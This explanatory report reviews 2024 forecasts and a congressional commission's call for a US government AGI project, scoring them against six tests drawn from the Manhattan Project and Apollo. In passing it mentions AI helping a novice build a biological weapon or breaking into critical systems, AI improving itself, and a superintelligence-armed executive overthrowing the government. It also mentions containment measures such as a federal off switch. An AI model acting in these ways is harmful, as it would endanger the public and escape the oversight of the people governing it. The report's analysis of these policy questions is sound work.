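# Forecasts of a US Government AGI Project and What Happened Instead, 2024 to 2026

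## What would count as a government-led AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. Private companies are trying to build it with money from investors and customers, and the leading companies are American. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), forecast that the US government would take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. Later that year a commission that advises Congress urged lawmakers to fund a program modelled on the Manhattan Project, the Second World War effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The federal government has since made several large announcements about AI, and officials have compared them to the Manhattan Project. Whether the forecast has fully or partly come true depends on what counts as a government-led AGI project, and people who use the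 phrase rarely define it.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people, though definitions vary. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defines it as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, without specifying by how much. A frontier company is a firm that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These firms need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which in practice means data centers full of specialized chips. Compute makes up so much of the cost that asking who pays for AGI is almost the same as asking who pays for the data centers.

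Nationalization happens when the government takes ownership or direct command of a private firm or its work. Under a contract, the government buys something that the firm can in principle refuse to sell, so even a large contract is not nationalization, though the two are easily confused. A regulation forbids or requires certain conduct, but the firm still chooses its own projects and pays for them. A subsidy covers part of the cost and leaves most decisions to the firm.

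Governments combine compulsory acquisition with contracting, sometimes at the same site. In early 1943, federal officials told about 1,500 people around Hanford, Washington, that the government had acquired their land under its war powers. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, the residents received small settlements and had 30 to 90 days to leave. The government contracted the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium plant on that land.

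### The Manhattan Project as an organization

President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, and civilian researchers ran the atomic bomb effort until 1942, when it began to need factories. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Department of Energy history, describes a change in the nature of the whole effort, with the Army Corps of Engineers taking over and the scientists moving into a supporting role.

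The Army established the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13, 1942, and on September 17 put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the entire project. Within two days Groves had obtained a production site in Tennessee that a more cautious predecessor had put off buying. The first test explosion came in July 1945 and the bombings of Japan in August. Congress then argued over who should take over the project. Davis, in *GOCO History in DOE*, recalls a "great debate" that ended with nuclear weapons work going to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the military.

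In Gosling's view, no single decision created the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt gave formal approval on December 28, 1942, but work on the Tennessee site was already under way by then, and the essential pieces had been in place for almost a year. An AGI project could also begin with commitments that accumulate well before any announcement, so the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that no project existed.

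By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original estimate had been about $148 million. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product. In today's economy of roughly $30 trillion, 0.4% would be about $120 billion a year. A handful of technology companies together now spend more than that on AI data centers.

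Congress knew almost nothing about where the money went. The Secretary of War discouraged members who inquired from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a blank check. Many of the project's own workers learned what they had been making from the radio, after Hiroshima. By Gosling's account, the Tennessee site at Oak Ridge was consuming one-seventh of all the power produced in the country by the end of the war, and even that did not give the secret away. (This is an awkward fact for anyone who hopes to judge such things from public sources. A newspaper reader in 1943 would have concluded, reasonably, that no bomb project existed.)

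Private companies built and ran most of the plants. DuPont, which had gained a reputation as a war profiteer in the First World War, resisted at first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), the company's president agreed only after a call from Roosevelt. DuPont then insisted on taking a fee of one dollar and giving all patents to the US government.

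At Oak Ridge, Kellex, a specially created offshoot of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg, designed the K-25 uranium plant, and Union Carbide operated it. Stone & Webster built the nearby electromagnetic plant, which Tennessee Eastman ran. The government owned the plants, laboratories and buildings, while the companies supplied the managers and much of the labor. The Atomic Energy Commission kept this arrangement, usually called "government-owned, contractor-operated".

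A government-led project need not be staffed by civil servants. If the US government took charge of AGI, the same researchers might well keep working for the same employers, but there would be a change in who set their goals, who paid for the work, and who owned the results.

### Six tests

The features of the Manhattan Project can come apart, and a program may have some of them without the rest. Six tests separate them:

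1. Goal: the program's stated aim is to build AGI. A program that uses AI to do something else, however grand, fails.
2. Money: public money pays for most of it.
3. Command: a federal official directs the research, which means deciding what the researchers pursue and what they drop. The power to forbid a step is not enough.
4. Consolidation: the leading companies' work is merged into one effort.
5. Secrecy: the research moves under security clearance, so that only people whom the government has vetted may take part.
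6. Ownership of results: the government owns or controls the system that comes out.

With "atomic bomb" substituted for "AGI", the Manhattan Project passes the tests for goal and funding. It passes the goal test easily, since the Congressional Research Service finds that it had a "clear and singular goal", although the people who knew that goal kept it secret.

The Manhattan Project also meets the command test, because government officials directed the research itself, regardless of who employed the researchers. In November 1942 the committee overseeing the project canceled work on the centrifuge, one of four competing ways to make bomb fuel, on the recommendation of Groves and the chemist James Conant. Two months later Groves told the contractors for the electromagnetic plant that the first unit had to be running by July 1, while the design of its tanks was still changing.

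It is less clear whether the Manhattan Project meets the consolidation criterion. In 1942 there were no bomb companies to merge. The leading groups were at universities, mainly Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley, and they competed keenly. The physicist Arthur Compton moved the reactor research to Chicago that spring, and a year later the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened to bring the weapons work together. But Groves continued to pursue several rival methods of making fuel, with different firms in charge of each, because nobody could tell which would work. The project still seems to pass, because everyone's results contributed to one weapon under one commander. Its example suggests that a merged AGI effort could keep a good deal of internal competition.

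The Manhattan Project clearly meets the secrecy and ownership tests. The government owned the bombs, the plants and DuPont's patents, and it never returned most of the real estate. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* lists Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos among the sites where the department still owns and manages the federal property.

The Apollo Moon program is a good second case because people cite it almost as often as the Manhattan Project and it looked quite different. Congress funded it in 1961, after the Soviet Union sent the first human into space. It cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Its peak share of the economy was the same as the Manhattan Project's, at 0.4%, but its peak share of federal spending was more than twice as large, at 2.2%.

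Apollo meets the criteria for goal (land people on the Moon and return them safely) and money. It meets the criterion for command because NASA, a federal agency, directed the program, and Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, was program director for most of the run-up to the first landing. It meets the criterion for ownership of results because the government was the customer for the technology and owned the spacecraft.

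Apollo fails the other two tests. NASA hired separate companies to build separate parts, including Grumman for the lunar lander and North American Aviation for the command module, and those companies remained independent. Nobody pooled the aerospace industry's research, though fitting the parts into a single vehicle arguably merged the work. NASA also worked largely in the open and broadcast the first landing live on television.

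The government clearly led Apollo, even though the program was neither consolidated nor secret. A project therefore counts as government-led if it passes the other four tests, all of which Apollo passes. For a forecast of "a Manhattan Project for AI" to come true, a project must pass all six.

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program to help Congress decide whether either was a good model for energy research, and its doubts apply fairly well to AI. Both programs had a goal that anyone could tell had been met, and both made things mainly for the government to use. Energy research has several goals that sometimes conflict, and its products must sell. AI resembles energy research in both respects. People disagree about what AGI is, so they may disagree about whether a program aims at it, which makes the goal test harder to apply than it was in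 1942. AI also already sells to the public, so frontier companies have a source of money that no private company building an atomic bomb or landing on the Moon could have had.

### Two objections to the comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Writers have compared AI to at least fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but in Gibbons's view the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. The essay examines three parts of that comparison that Gibbons thinks others have neglected: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

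Gibbons's argument about command starts from the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In AI, the people who make comparable decisions alone are company heads, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who choose when to release a model. A warhead does its damage directly and within the hour, while a model does its damage later, when people use it maliciously at scale. Gibbons grants that the analogy helps in one respect, by drawing attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person. He concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats.

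This bears most directly on the command test. Calling today's AI race a Manhattan Project implies that someone like Groves is in charge, but the people in that position are private executives answerable to boards and investors. It also complicates the ownership test, though that is an inference from Gibbons's argument, not a point the essay makes. In 1945, owning the bomb meant controlling its use. With a model that millions of people can use, the government might own the system but have little control over how people use it, or control its release without owning any of it. The argument about sole authority does not affect the tests of goal, money, consolidation and secrecy.

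The economic historian Adam Tooze addressed funding a few days later. Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of an essay for the Financial Times, treats the Manhattan Project as the model of state industrial policy. AI, by contrast, developed inside private companies, out of the search engine and advertising business. Technology firms first paid for it with their own cash, and Wall Street helped finance it as costs rose. In a companion piece in English, *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. On this account, AI in 2026 clearly fails the money test. But Tooze describes how companies finance AI now and gives no reason why public money could not replace private money later, particularly after a crash.

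### Forecast, recommendation and rhetoric

Tooze also thinks the White House likes the comparison to the Manhattan Project because it conveys both urgency and reassurance. If that is right, some statements about a new one are not claims about any program, so scoring them as predictions would be a mistake.

Aschenbrenner made a forecast with a date, which events can prove wrong. The congressional commission made a recommendation when it called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That may be good or bad advice, but it would not become a failed forecast if Congress did nothing.

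Energy Secretary Chris Wright was making a rhetorical comparison when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. So was the Energy Department in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." The post specifies no budget, director or date, so the six tests cannot be applied to it.

The categories overlap. A forecaster may welcome what he predicts, and advice to race usually rests on a forecast about what a rival will do. Rhetoric can also become policy if an official who has used the phrase "Manhattan Project" then asks Congress for the money. Energy Department officials also have a plainer reason to use the phrase, because their department descends directly from the Manhattan Engineer District and the project is part of its history.

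## The 2024 essays that forecast government control of AGI

On June 4, 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay series mostly about how quickly AI will improve. In Part IV, *The Project*, he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", which he called The Project. He insisted that he was describing what the US government would do whether or not anyone liked it, though he also thought it was the only sane option.

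Aschenbrenner, then in his early twenties, had graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked at the Future Fund, a foundation that collapsed in November 2022 when the fraud of its backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, came to light. He next joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than its human supervisors. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak.

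Aschenbrenner gave a longer version to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (June 2024). He said that when he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He said the company also held against him a memo he sent to the board about poor security, and telling outsiders that he thought AGI would become a government project. This is one side of a dispute, but if it is accurate, he had been making the forecast, and getting into trouble for it, for months before he published it.

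By September 2024 he described himself in a biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI, also called Situational Awareness. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, has put the fund at more than $1.5 billion. In *The Leopold Model* (2024), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged him sincere but noted that someone raising money has a reason to excite investors. This is mainly a reason for caution about his claims on the speed of AI progress, since a forecast that the government will take charge of the AI companies would not obviously attract people who want to invest in them.

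### How he expected it to happen

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with AI capability. He extrapolated trends in compute and efficiency, and expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, he predicted, companies would have trained models on clusters of chips costing more than $100 billion, and those models would be able to take over much of a remote employee's work, starting with software engineering.

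Then scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close. Aschenbrenner compared this to the experience of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw early that an atomic bomb was possible and was mocked until experiments persuaded his colleagues. During this period a demonstration frightens people, perhaps of an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems by itself. News that China has infiltrated the leading AI companies, a discovery he considered inevitable, might add to the alarm.

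In the scenario *Situational Awareness* describes, the mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027, and officials start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The military and the intelligence agencies step in. The leading companies "voluntarily" (the essay's quotation marks) agree to merge their efforts, much as AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electric power. Finally, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location while builders put up a trillion-dollar cluster at record speed. Aschenbrenner expected this last stage between late 2026 and 2028. He expected AI to be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

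His main precedent for Washington moving like this was Covid. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in government was taking the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of gross domestic product. The Manhattan Project also started slowly before it grew to an enormous scale. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research, and in 1941 the American uranium committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable.

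Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, drew a different lesson from Covid. The government did act, but well after it was too late, and after ordinary people had begun canceling events. If the government were equally late to AGI, at the pace Aschenbrenner expected, it might find that it was no longer in charge. Mowshowitz also pointed to the bird flu then spreading through American livestock, where officials were letting the farm lobby block testing. This example is useful because the government did eventually mobilize for Covid and the atomic bomb, and anyone who reasons only from those cases will expect it to mobilize every time. Aschenbrenner conceded part of this, calling the timing an open variable and saying he feared that the government might notice only once AI was already improving itself.

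The later links also depend on the first. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed that first link, arguing that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If capability stalls, Washington will not be alarmed and will have no reason to start The Project. The absence of any project in 2028 could therefore mean that Aschenbrenner was wrong about AI, in which case it would be little evidence of whether he was right about the government.

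### A defense contractor, more or less

Aschenbrenner thought The Project, which has been described as a Manhattan Project for AI, could involve literal nationalization of the AI companies, but he expected "a more suave orchestration". The companies might have the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which are private firms with shareholders, or they might form a joint venture with the large cloud computing providers and the government. He noted in a footnote that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so private companies would have an unusually large role in his version of The Project by the standards of weapons of mass destruction.

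Aschenbrenner told Patel that the government project would look closer to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 federal program that committed in advance to buy Covid vaccines from private manufacturers. The same companies would do the work, either under contract or because the president had used the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the government put its own orders first, to direct all their compute to the national effort. Once the dangerous period had passed, he expected AI companies to develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used what it had learned from building the B-47 and B-52 bombers to make the 707 airliner. Military uses of superintelligence would remain reserved for the government.

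He did not want to copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy from Congress. Lawmakers would have to approve the money, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the officials in charge.

The forecast is hard to score because it can be read in different ways. The more details Mowshowitz heard, the more The Project sounded to him like a private effort that then hands its results to the government. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the same essay as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner gave some support to both readings when he said in the interview that "ideally, you nationalize early enough to lock stuff down".

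If an ordinary defense contract is enough, "some form" of government project was almost certain to appear by 2028, because the Defense Department already buys from most large technology companies. The forecast is meaningful because of its more specific predictions, which are the merger, the secure site, the trillions from Congress, and an official in charge. On those points, it nearly meets the full Manhattan Project standard of six tests. Ownership of results is the least certain, because Aschenbrenner reserved only the military uses for the government and left the companies free to sell the rest.

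### The reasons, and the objections to them

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on officials finding his reasons convincing, whether or not they are good. But he thought officials would be convinced because the reasons were good, so the arguments that followed in the summer of 2024 were mostly about whether they were.

Aschenbrenner's first argument concerned theft. A trained model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. He argued that AI companies protected their weights and research methods so poorly that they were effectively handing them to China, and that no private company could stop a foreign intelligence service that made stealing them its top priority. Adequate protection, he thought, would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, limits on their freedom to leave, and work inside a SCIF, a facility built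 for handling government secrets. He thought this alone required a government project.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Aschenbrenner about a great deal but agreed almost entirely about the state of security at the AI companies. The dispute was over the remedy. Patel suggested that regulation could force the companies to protect themselves better while they stayed private. Other critics compared AI to electricity, which every modern weapon depends on in some way. Governments guard the blueprints of bombers and submarines without taking over the power industry, and AI might likewise be a general input that becomes a weapon only in the last few steps of production.

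Aschenbrenner had a partial answer to each. He told Patel that only the government has experience with security at this level, and that Russia, Iran and North Korea would try to steal the models even if China did not. As for electricity, he classed AGI with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet. If a model can break into military networks or design a pathogen as soon as it leaves the training cluster, there are no last few steps to guard. He also argued that intelligence agencies running a company's security would already control access to everything in it, which is how he got from protecting the models to a government project. That step seems too quick, because controlling who enters a building doesn't give an agency control over the research inside. On the six tests, the argument from theft gets as far as secrecy, and going further would require other arguments.

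Aschenbrenner's case for government control rested partly on safety. He expected that once AI could do AI research, a decade of progress would take about a year, and someone would have to make hard decisions very fast on poor information. In his example, a team with ambiguous test results must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, when the latest intelligence is that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thought companies in a commercial race would be tempted not to wait, and regulators who take years to write standards would be too slow to help.

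Patel asked whether a government project would bring the same bureaucracy. Aschenbrenner replied that it would be run more like a war, with a chain of command. He admitted he was not confident it would be competent, but he thought leaving AGI to startups would rely more on hope.

Gideon Futerman made a more basic objection in *Against Aschenbrenner* (July 2024), arguing that Aschenbrenner's essays would help bring about the race they described and make slower options, such as an international moratorium, harder to pursue. Futerman relied on the scholar Nathan Sears, who had studied how the great powers dealt with threats to all of humanity, including the atomic bomb, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. According to Sears, cooperation tended to fail when governments came to see a threat as a matter of national survival. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's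 essays and six of "humanity", and concluded that the essays were not a neutral description.

If Futerman is right, a government project in 2028 would be partly Aschenbrenner's own doing, which would make it weaker evidence that he understood Washington.

Aschenbrenner had already argued that a treaty with China would be unstable, because either side could break out of it and win. He thought it was better to build a clear lead, use some of that lead to work on safety, and then offer China a deal from a position of strength. When Mowshowitz showed him a draft of *The Leopold Model*, he confirmed that he was not recommending the pursuit of victory regardless of the consequences. He thought a close race would almost certainly end badly and that a single national effort was the way to avoid one. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks he wanted a race, but it does not really answer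 Futerman, because the size of the lead depends partly on how China reacts to an American Manhattan Project.

The most heated exchange with Patel was about who should be in command. Rebecca Gibbons's worry in 2026 about company heads who decide alone was already Aschenbrenner's worry in 2024, in a stronger form. He thought it quite plausible that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and without much help from employees, since AI would have replaced most of them by then. Against this he set the courts, Congress, and generals who refuse unlawful orders, which together had kept the government's own power in check for more than 200 years. The special governance arrangements of AI companies had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had fired Sam Altman and taken him back within days.)

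Patel said that whatever would let a company stage a coup would also let a president stage one, and that Donald Trump was the most likely president in 2025. He preferred to leave AI with private companies if progress turned out slower than Aschenbrenner expected, but if Aschenbrenner was right about the pace, both private and government ownership alarmed him. Because nationalization is very hard to undo, he suggested waiting until the pace of progress was clear.

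Aschenbrenner more or less agreed about waiting. He expected the government to be late, if anything, and did not think it would nationalize before the situation was clear. He responded to the danger of a coup by listing the checks that would apply to The Project: Congress would control the money, the courts would still operate, allied countries would have a say, and engineers would train the AI systems to follow the Constitution.

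This offers little reassurance because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, those institutions passed their tests when humans were the most capable things around, and superintelligence would end that. Congress can restrain a president by refusing to fund soldiers and tax collectors, but it is less clear what leverage it would have if the president needed neither. Mowshowitz did not side with Patel, however. He argued that whoever held superintelligence would in effect become the government, so leaving it in private hands would not be stable either. His reasoning supports Aschenbrenner's claim that officials would want to step in, but casts doubt on the claim that their intervention would go well.

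Aschenbrenner's last reason was that startups are the wrong kind of organization to hold such power. Patel thought Aschenbrenner was overlooking what private ownership had usually achieved. He expected companies to release AGI and businesses everywhere to use it, which would spread the benefits and the power, as happened in the Industrial Revolution. He added that many private firms already control dangerous things, such as fertilizer plants and water supplies, without trying to rule anyone. Aschenbrenner replied that a fertilizer company cannot overthrow the United States. He also thought the cost of the computers would leave only two or three serious competitors, one of which might be six months ahead.

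Patel also objected on practical grounds. Only private institutions knew how to build these systems, and he doubted that merging several rival research teams, each with its own way of training models, would speed up the work. Aschenbrenner replied that Google's merger of its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, had been somewhat messy but had turned out well. Patel answered that those laboratories had belonged to the same company.

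Aschenbrenner conceded more about private funding than he seemed to notice. He said Microsoft could raise hundreds of billions of dollars by itself, and that a trillion-dollar cluster was "possible privately, but it's going to be tough". He thought the government would be needed for speed. His forecast that Congress would pay therefore depended on a judgment that private investors would be too slow, which he held fairly loosely.

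### Soft nationalization

In August 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, published a rival forecast, *Soft Nationalization*, by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke. They agreed that alarm about national security would draw the US government into AI, but they did not think it would lead to anything like The Project. They expected the government to gain control gradually, using whatever combination of measures met its concerns at the time, with outright takeover only as a last resort.

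They thought a takeover was unlikely for several reasons. American policymakers tend to believe that the country leads in AI because of private competition, and since the 1980s they have mostly moved work from government to the private sector. The companies were also too big to take over easily. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia, which had about 80% of the market for AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. The government could take only the AI laboratories, but the companies had planned their futures around AI and would fight in the courts and in Congress. Most importantly, a takeover would be unnecessary if the government wanted to keep models away from China and control their use in weapons, because it could do both without running the companies.

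Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of measures, which they called levers. Most run from something quite ordinary to something drastic:

| Lever | A mild form | A drastic form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Permanent government liaisons inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | A national agency that absorbs key teams |
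| Limits on development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on research above some threshold |
| Limits on customers | Disclosure of major customers | The government as sole distributor |
| Limits on use | Reports on use and misuse | Government control of every deployment |
| Limits on compute | Reports on chips and clusters | Public ownership of major clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Government employment of key researchers |
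| Research secrecy | Classification of some research | Government ownership of the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of incidents | Federal audits that include simulated attacks |
| Containment | Isolated environments for testing | A federal off switch |
| Shareholding | A minority stake | A complete buyout |
| Profits and taxes | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

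Most people would call several items in the right-hand column nationalization. A complete buyout is nationalization on any definition, and a national agency that absorbs the key teams is close to The Project. Early readers complained that the other column hardly counts as nationalization, since contracts and inspections are ordinary government business. A forecast this broad is difficult to refute. It gives no dates, so almost any increase in federal involvement fits it, and only a sudden takeover or a complete withdrawal would clearly count against it.

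Cheng and Katzke described three dated scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers, and the government restricts where researchers may travel and work. In the middle one, set in 2029, Chinese drone swarms alarm the Pentagon, and the government puts its own representatives on company boards. Only the third, set in 2035, includes a full takeover, and the government takes over a small biotechnology firm rather than a company like Google. The firm's AI can design viruses to kill particular groups of people.

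Cheng and Katzke also exaggerated their distance from Aschenbrenner by treating The Project as total nationalization, when he had mostly talked about contracts and a joint venture. The two forecasts do differ on what form government control would take. Aschenbrenner expected a single effort to appear rather suddenly, with the companies merged under one chain of command. Cheng and Katzke expected several companies to keep competing under a growing number of federal controls, with no single project and perhaps no clear moment when the government took over. That outcome would fail the consolidation test and probably the money test, but it might pass the secrecy test. The command test is harder to judge, because a government that can forbid a training run has considerable power over research without directing it.

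### Other forecasts from 2024

*The Leopold Model* comes closest to giving a probability. Mowshowitz gave an 85% chance that the trends in computing and model performance would continue for a while and, if they did, about a 50% chance that the models' abilities would rise roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. He thought some form of soft nationalization was about 70% likely if Aschenbrenner's timetable was roughly right. He did not multiply these figures, but their product is about 30%. It is only a rough guide, because he warned that he held the numbers lightly and that they were not consistent with one another. He also doubted that soft nationalization would give the government real control, noting that Boeing did not seem to him to be under firm public control.

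Some people in and around government seem to have held a similar conditional view. A few months before the interview, Patel had asked people working on AI policy in Washington how likely nationalization was. They told him that it was very hard to do, that nobody had done it for a long time, and that the law limited what the government could take. When he asked whether those limits would hold for superintelligence, they said they supposed it would be nationalized. Aschenbrenner called this a short summary of his own view. The evidence is weak because it comes from unnamed people answering a leading question, but it suggests that legal obstacles mattered less to them once they accepted the premise of superintelligence.

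People promoting responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, had made a related prediction to Patel. They told him that without such policies, someone would misuse AI badly and nationalization would follow. They hoped to prevent this, and presented the policies as a way to keep AI development in private hands. They gave no date for when nationalization would happen.

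The table lists the claims specific enough to check against events. Where Aschenbrenner gave no separate date for a step, the table uses the latest date he gave for The Project as a whole.

| Who | Claim | By when | Tests it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Officials seriously debate a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | None; this comes before a project |
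| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Some form of government AGI project exists, with the government "at the helm" | 2027 or 2028 | Goal, command |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | The leading companies merge their efforts | 2028 | Consolidation |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | 2028 | Money |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Secrecy |
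| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Military uses of superintelligence remain reserved for the government | About 2030, when he expected superintelligence | Ownership of results, in part |
| Aschenbrenner, to Patel | At the least, intelligence agencies run security at the AI companies | No date | Secrecy |
| Cheng and Katzke | Federal control grows step by step, without a consolidated project | No date | Parts of command and secrecy; consolidation fails |
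| Cheng and Katzke | The US does not slow frontier AI without an international agreement that includes rivals such as China | No date | None |
| Mowshowitz, *The Leopold Model* | Some form of soft nationalization, at about 70%, if AI advances as fast as Aschenbrenner expected | 2027 or 2028, on Aschenbrenner's timetable | Parts of command and secrecy |
| Policy staff in Washington, to Patel | The government nationalizes superintelligence if companies build it | No date | Command, ownership of results |

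## The China commission's call for a Manhattan Project, November 2024

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official advisory body, put a Manhattan Project for AGI first on its yearly list of recommendations to Congress. Aschenbrenner had predicted a similar government project in the essays he published five months earlier.

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to monitor the effects of permanent normal trade relations with China, which lawmakers approved at about the same time. According to USCC's *About Us*, the commission belongs to the legislative branch, and its job is to investigate, report and recommend. It cannot fund a program or give orders to a federal agency, and Congress does not have to follow its advice.

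The four party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of the 12 commissioners. A Democratic leader chose Michael Kuiken, who had spent two decades on congressional staffs and who first proposed the AGI program to his colleagues on the commission. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, a podcast interview, Kuiken said that people in Congress spend their days on the "alligators closest to the boat", while the commission tries to look at more distant problems. On that view, a recommendation can be useful even if Congress doesn't act on it for years.

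Some news coverage failed to distinguish the commission from Congress. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, wrongly attributed the push to Congress, which had not voted on the proposal.

### What the commission asked for

All 12 commissioners voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations, and they singled out ten as the most important. In the first recommendation, which is about 130 words long, they urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to AGI and acquire it, and they listed two measures for doing so.

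Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress usually appropriates money one year at a time. A multiyear contract would give a company a customer it could plan around when deciding whether to build something that will take many years to pay off. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defense supply system, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

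The commissioners named no sum, no agency, no director and no deadline.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did every kind of mental work as well as an ordinary professional would meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. Anyone running the program would need to know which standard applied in order to tell when the work was finished. MeriTalk, a trade publication, and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, so the commission seems to have put out two wordings.

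### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Production Act, the law that Aschenbrenner thought a president might use to direct the companies' compute. The Commerce Department oversees the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which gives defense orders priority. An authorized buyer marks an order with a rating, and the supplier must generally accept the order. If the supplier cannot fill all its orders on time, it fills rated orders before unrated ones. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

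There are two ratings, DO and DX. The Pentagon puts the lower one, DO, on most of its routine purchases. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and few programs have the DX rating because only the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary can approve it for a defense program.

In June 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave a DX rating to the MRAP, a heavily armored truck built to survive roadside bombs in Iraq. Its manufacturers could then get armor steel and tires ahead of companies making other military vehicles. Several rival firms built the trucks without having to merge. Congress also appropriated more than $20 billion for the program, and without that money there would have been few orders to prioritize.

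The rating provides no funding, although MeriTalk described it as a source of top funding for AI. It applies to orders that support an approved government program, so it would not help a company buy chips for its commercial business. It also doesn't give anyone the power to direct research. In 2026, officials threatened to use the act to force a company to hand over or change a model, which would stretch the act much further.

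The rating might have sped up deliveries less than the commissioners hoped. It could have brought transformers and turbines to a government data center sooner, but the most advanced AI chips came mainly from factories in Taiwan, where the act does not apply. DX orders also have no priority over one another. Giving the rating to everything in an "ecosystem" would make it less useful for each item, and AI orders would compete on equal terms with orders for the weapons programs that already had it.

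### What the commissioners said they meant

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that the countries that first exploit a period of rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. He said that a lack of energy infrastructure was holding up the training of large models, and suggested faster permits for data centers as one example of how government and industry could work together. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission offered no specific funding plan.

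In February 2025 Axios asked Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, what the project would involve. Kuiken said that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also been contracts with industry.

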